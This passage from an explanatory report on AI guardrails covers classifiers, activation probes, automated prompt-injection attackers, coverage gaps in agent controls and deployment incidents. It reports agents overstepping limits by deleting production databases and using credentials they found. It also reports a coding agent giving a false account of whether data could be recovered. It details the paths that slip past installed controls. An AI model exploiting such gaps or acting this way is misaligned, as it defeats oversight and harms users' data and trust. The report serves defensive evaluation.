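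Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier without a new training method. They took the existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and ran it on whole exchanges. This used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because an even smaller model had previously checked the replies.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the compute needed, the researchers arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first classifier's threshold can be low because its false alarms use some extra compute but do not affect the user.

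A cascade protects less than a stack in which either layer can block, because an attack on a cascade needs to get past only one of the classifiers. The second, better classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, so the cascade misses at least as many attacks as the second classifier would miss alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal red-teaming data. At that setting, the first classifier sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the second.

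The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although updating the better classifier alone gave a threefold reduction. The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the better one. If the better classifier uses one unit per exchange, 100 exchanges took about 33 units in the first stage and 10 in the second. The first stage accounted for 77% of the total, so any further large reduction had to come from there.

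### A probe inside the guarded model

A language model computes a large set of internal numbers, its activations, for every token it reads or writes. A linear probe reuses these numbers to detect harmful content. Let ψₜ be the activations from all the model's layers at token t, joined into one long list. The probe calculates a score zₜ and converts it into a probability pₜ that the exchange is harmful:

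zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

W is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe is complicated because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, because one of the two replies is labelled "harmful".

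Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first was to average the scores over a sliding window of M tokens, with M = 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

One token with an unusually high score is then less likely to get the exchange flagged. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number.

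The second change was to weight the training loss towards the tokens where the probe gives the highest scores:

loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

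In a simplified example, suppose the probe's averaged scores at three points in a reply are −4, −4 and 3. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06, compared with 2.7 if all three points counted equally, so scoring the opening as harmless adds little to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. Training therefore strongly discourages a confident false alarm at any point, which suits a system where one flag stops the rest of the reply.

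The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, only slightly more than against a classifier fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse without the averaging, without the weighting, or with fewer layers. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

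This was a static test. The probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed studied did well on ordinary prompts but blocked nothing in their attack on the main target model.

### The final ensemble

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

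For example, if the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25, which leans slightly towards harmless. The probe's score still counts after the probe has flagged an exchange, whereas in the earlier cascade the second classifier alone determined the outcome.

In the static test, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, probably because their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights using the same attacks on which they reported the results. This makes the combination look better than it is, but probably only slightly, because equal weights did almost as well.

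Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The design relies heavily on this claim, because the second classifier never reads an exchange if the probe's score stays low. Only an adaptive test can show whether that reliance is justified.

### Four rounds of attacks

Anthropic paid outside participants to attack each version. They looked for a single strategy that would get answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details, and an answer counted as a success if it got at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a high-risk finding.

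| System | High-risk findings | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Cost (first system = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
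| Probe and classifier ensemble | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The intervals were calculated for this report from the counts, on the assumption that findings occur independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier was substantially more robust than the first system, with less than half the rate of findings. The counts are too small to establish this. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or none.

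Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so the rates are worth comparing directly. If the two systems had the same underlying rate, the 15 findings would be split at least this strongly in the exchange classifier's favour about a quarter of the time. Even for the first and last systems, chance alone would produce a result as favourable as the one observed about 15% of the time.

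The evidence is somewhat better for the three redesigns together, which had 8 findings in 993,000 queries. If nothing had improved, a result this favourable would occur about one time in 22. This suggests that the newer designs did better as a group, but it doesn't show which change helped. The uncertainty is also larger than these calculations imply, because one participant may send thousands of related queries while developing a single attack.

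The time attackers needed is no more conclusive. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the only finding against the final system took 30 hours, longer than the first finding against any other system. But the first finding tends to come sooner when there are more findings, and the first system had 13. They acknowledge that this measure depends heavily on the amount of red-teaming, so they use the rate per query as their main result.

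### What else changed between rounds

The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for the last system, because its probe reads Sonnet 4.5's activations, which makes the model part of its own guardrail.

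Before the third round, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Participants with a partial success then had less reason to report it, which could lower the count of high-risk findings even if the guardrail were no better. But Anthropic also gave participants practice questions with their grading criteria, which probably made attacks easier to develop. The net effect is unknown.

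No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in the required detail, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The table counts only what the bounty participants found, so it gives little indication of what experts with more time and better tools could do.

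Government testers had similar success against other versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes universal jailbreaks found by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had given them design documents, unguarded models and direct access to classifier scores. One discovery led the company to restructure the guardrail instead of patching it against that attack. In 2026, UK AISI reported universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

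The attacks themselves therefore support the exchange classifier more strongly than the fall from 13 findings to 2 does. If a disguised reply makes sense only with the prompt, a classifier that doesn't see the prompt lacks the information to recognise it, and one convincing example is enough to show this. The counts are only weak evidence that the new classifier uses that information well.

Improving the classifier also does not fix faults in the surrounding software. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole installed system.

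### Refusals and cost

Anthropic measured the final system's refusals in a shadow deployment, in which a guardrail scores live traffic without affecting users. During December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first system, a change Anthropic describes as an 87% drop.

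That comparison exaggerates the improvement. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals when Anthropic added the first classifiers, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it was not statistically significant. In the later production data, the first system refused 0.073% of queries and the final one 0.050%, a reduction of about a third. The two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. Small differences between these rates may reflect differences in traffic, since the figures for the earlier systems come from each system's first week in production and the final system's figure comes from a month of shadow deployment.

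Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused, including any harmful ones. False alarms therefore affect at most 0.05% of traffic. They may still be a serious problem for chemists and biologists, because most traffic is unrelated to their subjects and keeps the average low.

The reduction in computing overhead is much clearer. The first classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and the final system needs only 3.5% of that extra computing. It should therefore add about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%. A company can measure overhead precisely on ordinary traffic, whereas its estimate of robustness may depend on one or two successful attacks.

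### Redesigns after launch

Anthropic continued to redesign its classifiers in 2026. Before it released Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic and outside testers attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity abilities. Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had a way around some of the safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Because the classifier was trained against that technique, the figure doesn't show how much work an attacker would need to find a variation. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, but Anthropic didn't publish a figure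 for the increase.

False alarms prompted the next redesign. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the team rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology questions then went to the less capable model about 85% less often.

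Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no miss rate. Rewriting the constitution may have reduced false alarms by making the classifier better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, but a more lenient classifier would also produce fewer false alarms. Only the miss rates before and after the rewrite could distinguish between the two explanations.

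### An automated attacker for a browser agent

Constitutional Classifiers mainly defend against users who want forbidden information. In the invoice agent's case, the user is honest and the attack is in something the agent reads. OpenAI has the same problem with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack this agent. The process works as follows:

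1. The attacker proposes the text of a prompt injection.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had encountered the text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the text, and may repeat the simulation several times before it commits to a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for success, so it becomes more likely to use strategies that have worked.

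OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show them. The rewards used to train this attacker help only if they reflect real harm, since an attacker trained on a faulty measure of success will learn to exploit the fault.

The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Some got the agent to carry out harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

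OpenAI uses these findings in two ways. It trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed, which changes the model but not the guardrails around it. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. Its staff also study records of successful attacks to find ways to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and system-level safeguards. When they observe a new technique in a real attack, they can reproduce it in the same loop.

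The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes, and others led OpenAI to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also tested its monitoring against universal jailbreaks that the institute had found.

OpenAI published no success rates for the December update to Atlas, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. Some figures are available for a later attacker, GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses in training its production models. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which The Hacker News (2026) names as the baseline. That could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, which would leave very different risks.

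According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol resists 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used in training, so this figure may overestimate the model's resistance to other attackers. The remaining 0.05% matters if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to test injections hidden in images, so OpenAI still uses human testers for both.

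### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The strongest prompt injections now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns that filters on incoming text usually miss them, because recognising them is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI therefore also tries to limit the damage when an attack on the agent succeeds. Its Safe Url mechanism checks whether an action would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and prompts the agent to try another approach. Atlas uses this check when the agent opens a page or creates a bookmark.

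Like the invoice company's supplier list, the check does not have to recognise the deception. But its protection depends on covering every way out and on users reading what they confirm.

Atlas remained vulnerable to other attacks after these changes. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their guardrails.

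## Evidence from deployed agents: coverage, live traffic and incidents

Tests on recorded tool calls cannot show whether every payment passes through the invoice company's gate, because that depends on how the company has installed the agent. For example, an agent that can also run programs could write a short script that contacts the bank directly.

### Which actions reach a guardrail

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured coverage by comparing a guardrail's log with what the operating system recorded. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a direct network connection or a job submitted to the computer's scheduler. They also described eight designs for installed controls, ranging from no control to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Between these are designs such as gateways in front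 of tool servers and permission checks in the agent software.

The guardscope software first analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then replays 15 fixed actions on real agent software, with no language model involved, while a kernel sensor records what happens. An action counts as checked if the control made a decision about it, prevented if something else blocked it, and bypassed if it took effect without a decision. Before each run, guardscope attempts a forbidden action and continues only if the control refuses it. Without this test, a control that had not finished starting up would seem to have gaps.

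Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs on an agent program called Pi. They repeated one design on a second program, OpenClaw, and got the same results. One of the eight designs combined the agent software's permission checks with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. This combination checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions (53% of the total), which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials directly.

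The 53% comes from actions that Toyoda and colleagues chose, which cover only four of the 15 paths, so it does not estimate how much agents usually do unchecked. An agent that starts programs through an ordinary shell tool would trigger the permission checks. Their more general analysis of the designs, which is mostly untested, implies that a simple gateway always checks one path, the agent software's permission checks cover five, and a kernel control could cover at least 13. Five paths, including scheduled jobs and programs that keep running after the tool call ends, bypass every design outside the kernel, so adding more controls of those kinds would not close these gaps.

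ActPlane, the kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, had nearly the opposite gap in coverage. It checked seven of the 15 actions but missed all seven tool calls and one network message. Combined with the permission checks, it would have covered 14 actions, although they did not test the two together. A kernel control also has less information about each action. It could detect the invoice agent's connection to the bank but not the supplier or the amount.

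Even an approver that receives every command may not know what the command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command does not show. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool. With six existing approval systems, between 35.3% and 94.1% of these tasks ended in harm. Their system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judges the effects before making them permanent. With it, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. This works for files, which the system can restore, but the invoice company cannot test a bank transfer this way.

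### Checks that do not run

A check may also fail to run on the cases that need it most. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, studied an agent that builds interactive pages from users' requests. The developers wanted to know which of 13 automatic checks were good enough to block a build. Xu compared each check's results with later outcomes for the build, counting it as broken if a judge rejected it or a user complained.

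Only two checks clearly separated broken builds from acceptable ones. The better one flagged 27% of broken builds and 5% of acceptable ones. Three others flagged at least 96% of both groups, and three never flagged anything. One of those three was supposed to detect blank screens, but in a separate sample it missed all 90 builds that people had labelled blank.

Some checks have to load the page, and the software skipped them if loading seemed unsafe. Across four runs, it skipped them on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones, and recorded every skip as a pass, so no check that loads the page could catch more than about 84% of broken builds. Xu recommends recording "did not run" separately from "ran and found nothing".

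A judge can also notice a problem without affecting the release decision. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used generated conversations to test a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the release gate failed none of them because it checked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of fixed assertions. In one batch of 100 conversations that the gate passed, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

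### Claude Code's auto mode

The most detailed public figures for a guardrail on live tool calls come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked the user to approve commands and file edits before carrying them out. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan by November 2026.

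Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, along with any narrow permissions the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a classifier, because the user can review them through version control.
3. The classifier assesses everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

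The classifier is a two-stage cascade, like the one Anthropic tried for its Constitutional Classifiers. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow a bad action, and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. A separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds a likely prompt injection.

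| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches". The second stage removes most false alarms but more than doubles the miss rate on these actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission for the action.

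The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the sample is small. If it represents 9 misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier could be better or worse at catching those.

### How auto mode did in outside tests

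In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but its scope was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the classifier never assessed. When agents could not use the expected command to clean up a system, they often edited its state files instead.

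The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did assess and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so these figures do not contradict Anthropic's lower ones. They show that auto mode is much weaker when a request is ambiguous, which is also when a user might most want protection.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the change, which followed two weeks of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

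Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of auto mode's own effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that rate would mean about two successes in 2,160, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. The attacks were also tuned to an older Claude model, not to auto mode. Willison, an independent software developer, has asked for more outside confirmation of the result.

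Outside confirmation is hard because Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code. *Ajar* (2026) therefore had to test it inside Claude Code, using the system prompt to make the agent propose particular calls. When the same instructions appeared in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. A tester who overlooked this could mistake calls the user had authorised for classifier failures.

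### Approval by habit

Auto mode replaces a human check, so its value depends on how well people performed it. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The difference between plans and actions is more telling, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve but only 3% of individual actions.

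Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

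The testers had little to lose, since the code was not theirs, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what the study measured. People may well be more careful with their own production database. Still, the decline over a session is good evidence that repeated prompts reduce attention.

A human prompt would also have added little protection behind the classifier. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught only 6, or 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so they did worse on the commands where a second check was most needed. A manager at the invoice company who confirms dozens of payments a day may not notice the fraudulent one. Asking for confirmation less often, and only for payments that matter, would probably work better.

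Anthropic also compared live sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and the data came only from accounts that had opted in.

Anthropic's percentages do not establish its conclusion that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions, because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode, the reported rates would amount to 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The controlled study avoids both problems and is stronger evidence, at least for obviously dangerous commands.

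### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his production database during a code freeze. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Both that instruction and the freeze were text the agent was supposed to follow, and nothing outside the model stopped it from changing the live data.

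The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is no more reliable, because it is text the model produced when asked for a reason, not a record of what caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit also improved its recovery system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is the most important change, because it protects production data even if the agent ignores its instructions, provided the agent has no other access to production.

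Users still often rely on written instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in the files that give Claude Code its project instructions, and estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them. Its human labels suggest that the true share is lower. Permission patterns can block a command or a file path, but they cannot enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on a file's content. The 16.6% estimate is much lower than the 74% that Hong and colleagues found code could enforce, largely because they allowed for checks written specially for each policy.

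### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging (test) environment. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that the agent deleted the production database and its backups.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway's API a single request to delete the storage volume. PocketOS says in The Daily WTF that it had created the token to manage web domains and did not know the token could also delete data. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make that choice obvious.

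Railway already had a guardrail against this kind of mistake. When a user deleted a volume through the dashboard, as people usually did, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. But the agent used the API, which erased the volume immediately. The backups also appeared to be gone, although Railway later recovered all the data.

Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups, and says it will make token permissions clearer. The delay protects against any deletion, whether by an agent, a person or someone using a stolen token. Narrower tokens are still necessary because an agent with a broad one could do things that a delay cannot reverse, such as copying customers' data.

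In tests, agents also use credentials they find. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an agent tried to call a destructive calendar function with every credential it had found, including an administrator's token from a backup file. An enforced gate blocked the call seven times. Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode should block includes searching for other access tokens after a login error.

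### Failures that nobody had noticed

Both deletions became public because a customer noticed the loss and complained. Other failures are discovered only when someone searches for them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three incidents, a model taking part in a hacking exercise had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

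These agents were being evaluated, not used in a product, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off their cybersecurity safeguards. The remaining protection was supposed to be isolation from the internet. The prompt told the models they had no internet access, but a partner company had misconfigured the test environment. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the earliest incident dated from April, and neither company knew about the open connection until additional monitoring revealed it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring and strengthened its isolated test environments.

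Unlike most incident counts, this review reports the number of runs in which the failure could have happened. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Neither count can be converted into a failure rate, because the number of tasks agents performed is unknown. Incidents could rise because agents have become less safe, because more people use them, or because companies have started looking harder for incidents.

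Incident records can also be wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry partly written by AI, refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin recovered his data. A designer relying on it might wrongly conclude that Replit had no working backup. The missing safeguard was a barrier between the agent and the production database.

Companies also choose which failures to describe. Anthropic's August article gives three examples of damage that auto mode prevented inside the company, but none of damage it failed to prevent. Railway and PocketOS each had reason to emphasise the other's part in the deletion. Both accounts say that the token had broad permissions and that the deletion took effect immediately, so those details are more reliable than either company's view of who was at fault.

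Counting how often a guardrail blocks actions is not enough to show how many of those actions were dangerous; someone has to examine them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and cites this as evidence that auto mode was "doing real work". But at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block, assuming independent errors. False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure.

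Misses are harder to measure because they are mixed in with the other actions that the guardrail allowed. As with joint misses, a random sample would have to be large. If one allowed action in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling more heavily from risky actions, such as payments to new accounts, would reduce the work, as long as the company corrected for this when calculating the overall rate.

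## Experiments on correcting a blocked action within a task

Suppose a supplier on the invoice company's list is owed £2,000, but someone has altered the account number on its invoice. The agent proposes paying the new account, and the guardrail blocks the payment because that account is not on the list. This prevents a fraud but leaves the real supplier unpaid. The software around the agent can now do one of four things:

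- It can end the task, and the supplier waits until a person notices.
- It can tell the agent only that the payment did not go through. The agent has to guess why, and may propose the same payment again.
- It can tell the agent that the account is not on the supplier list. The agent can then look up the listed account or ask a manager.
- It can replace the account number with the listed one, check the new payment and make it, without consulting the agent's model.

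The third option, in-task feedback, is to tell the agent why the guardrail blocked an action so that the agent can revise it in the same task. The fourth option, repair, requires the least from the agent but depends most on assumptions about what the company wants. For example, if the whole invoice were forged, the repair would send the real supplier £2,000 that the company doesn't owe.

### Rewriting text that fails a check

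In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared ways of correcting text before studying tool calls. Their system scores each answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency, and fails any answer whose overall score is below 7. Four language models answered prompts on subjects such as health care, law and programming. Of 4,276 answers, 426 (10.0%) failed.

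Verma and colleagues tried to correct each failed answer in three ways, with up to three attempts each. In a blind retry, the model answered again without feedback on what was wrong. In self-repair, the same model revised its answer using the system's criticisms. In the third method, a second model, tuned for safety and instructed to satisfy all eight criteria, rewrote the answer. GPT-5.2 rated the usefulness of the results from 1 to 5.

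| Method | Passed | Passed, counting five qualities | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original failing answers | – | – | 4.70 |
| Blind retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Self-repair with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The second column of results leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which more than 80% of all answers failed.

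Blind retry is the right baseline because a model that tries again will sometimes do better by luck. Self-repair got 48 more of the 426 answers to pass than blind retry, a modest gain, but it also made 21 answers worse. Nearly all of the second model's rewrites passed, but they lost 22.3% of the judged usefulness. Verma and colleagues report no significant loss of usefulness from self-repair (p = 0.177), but that test compares self-repair with blind retry, not with the original answers. Average usefulness was slightly above the original for both methods.

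The authors work for Responsible AI Labs, which sells the system, and they define failure by a threshold on its own score. The same system criticises an answer and then scores the revision, so the 96.9% partly measures how well a model can use the system's feedback to pass the system's own test. Nobody checked the scores against human judgement, and scores from the system's fast and thorough modes correlate only moderately (0.46).

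### Explaining a denied tool call

In their last experiment, Verma and colleagues tested four models on 400 tool-call scenarios under four conditions, for a total of 6,400 runs. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out an unsafe call in 10.6% of runs. Checking only the agent's text reduced this to 8.1%, and checking each tool call before it ran reduced it to 7.7%. When the system also returned its criticism of a blocked call so that the agent could revise its plan, the rate was 7.1%.

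The fall from 10.6% to 7.1% is statistically significant, but the check with feedback did not differ significantly from the check alone (p = 0.614). Feedback had little chance to make a difference because the agents attempted only 31 revisions. One model, GPT-5.3, had a slightly higher unsafe rate with feedback than without it.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The text gives task completion rates of 70% to 71% in every condition, while a figure shows 34% to 38%, though both show little change between conditions. The p-values match comparisons of about 960 runs per condition, not the stated 1,600, perhaps because the unsafe rates cover only some of the scenarios.

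LeanGuard allows a better test of explanations, because the same formal policy decided which calls to deny whether or not the agent received a reason. The table compares denials with and without explanations, which Sankar and colleagues tested on τ²-bench in 1,390 episodes each. Explained denials included hints such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

| After a denial | Bare denial | With reason and hint |
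|---|---|---|
| Calls stopped | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |

An action counts as carried out properly if the agent first met the missing requirement, such as looking up the customer or getting their confirmation. Explanations made this more likely (p = 0.02) and reduced pointless repetition, but agents still rarely recovered, partly because many denied actions were not allowed in any form.

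Explaining denials raised task success by 2 points over bare denials, but this gain could be chance (p = 0.13). Much of it seems to be, because there were about 28 more solved episodes, while the number of solved episodes containing a recovery rose only from 25 to 35. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did worse with explanations. It solved 43 tasks only with bare denials, but in 35 of these it never received a denial in the explanation condition, so explanations cannot have caused those failures.

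### Catching ordinary mistakes

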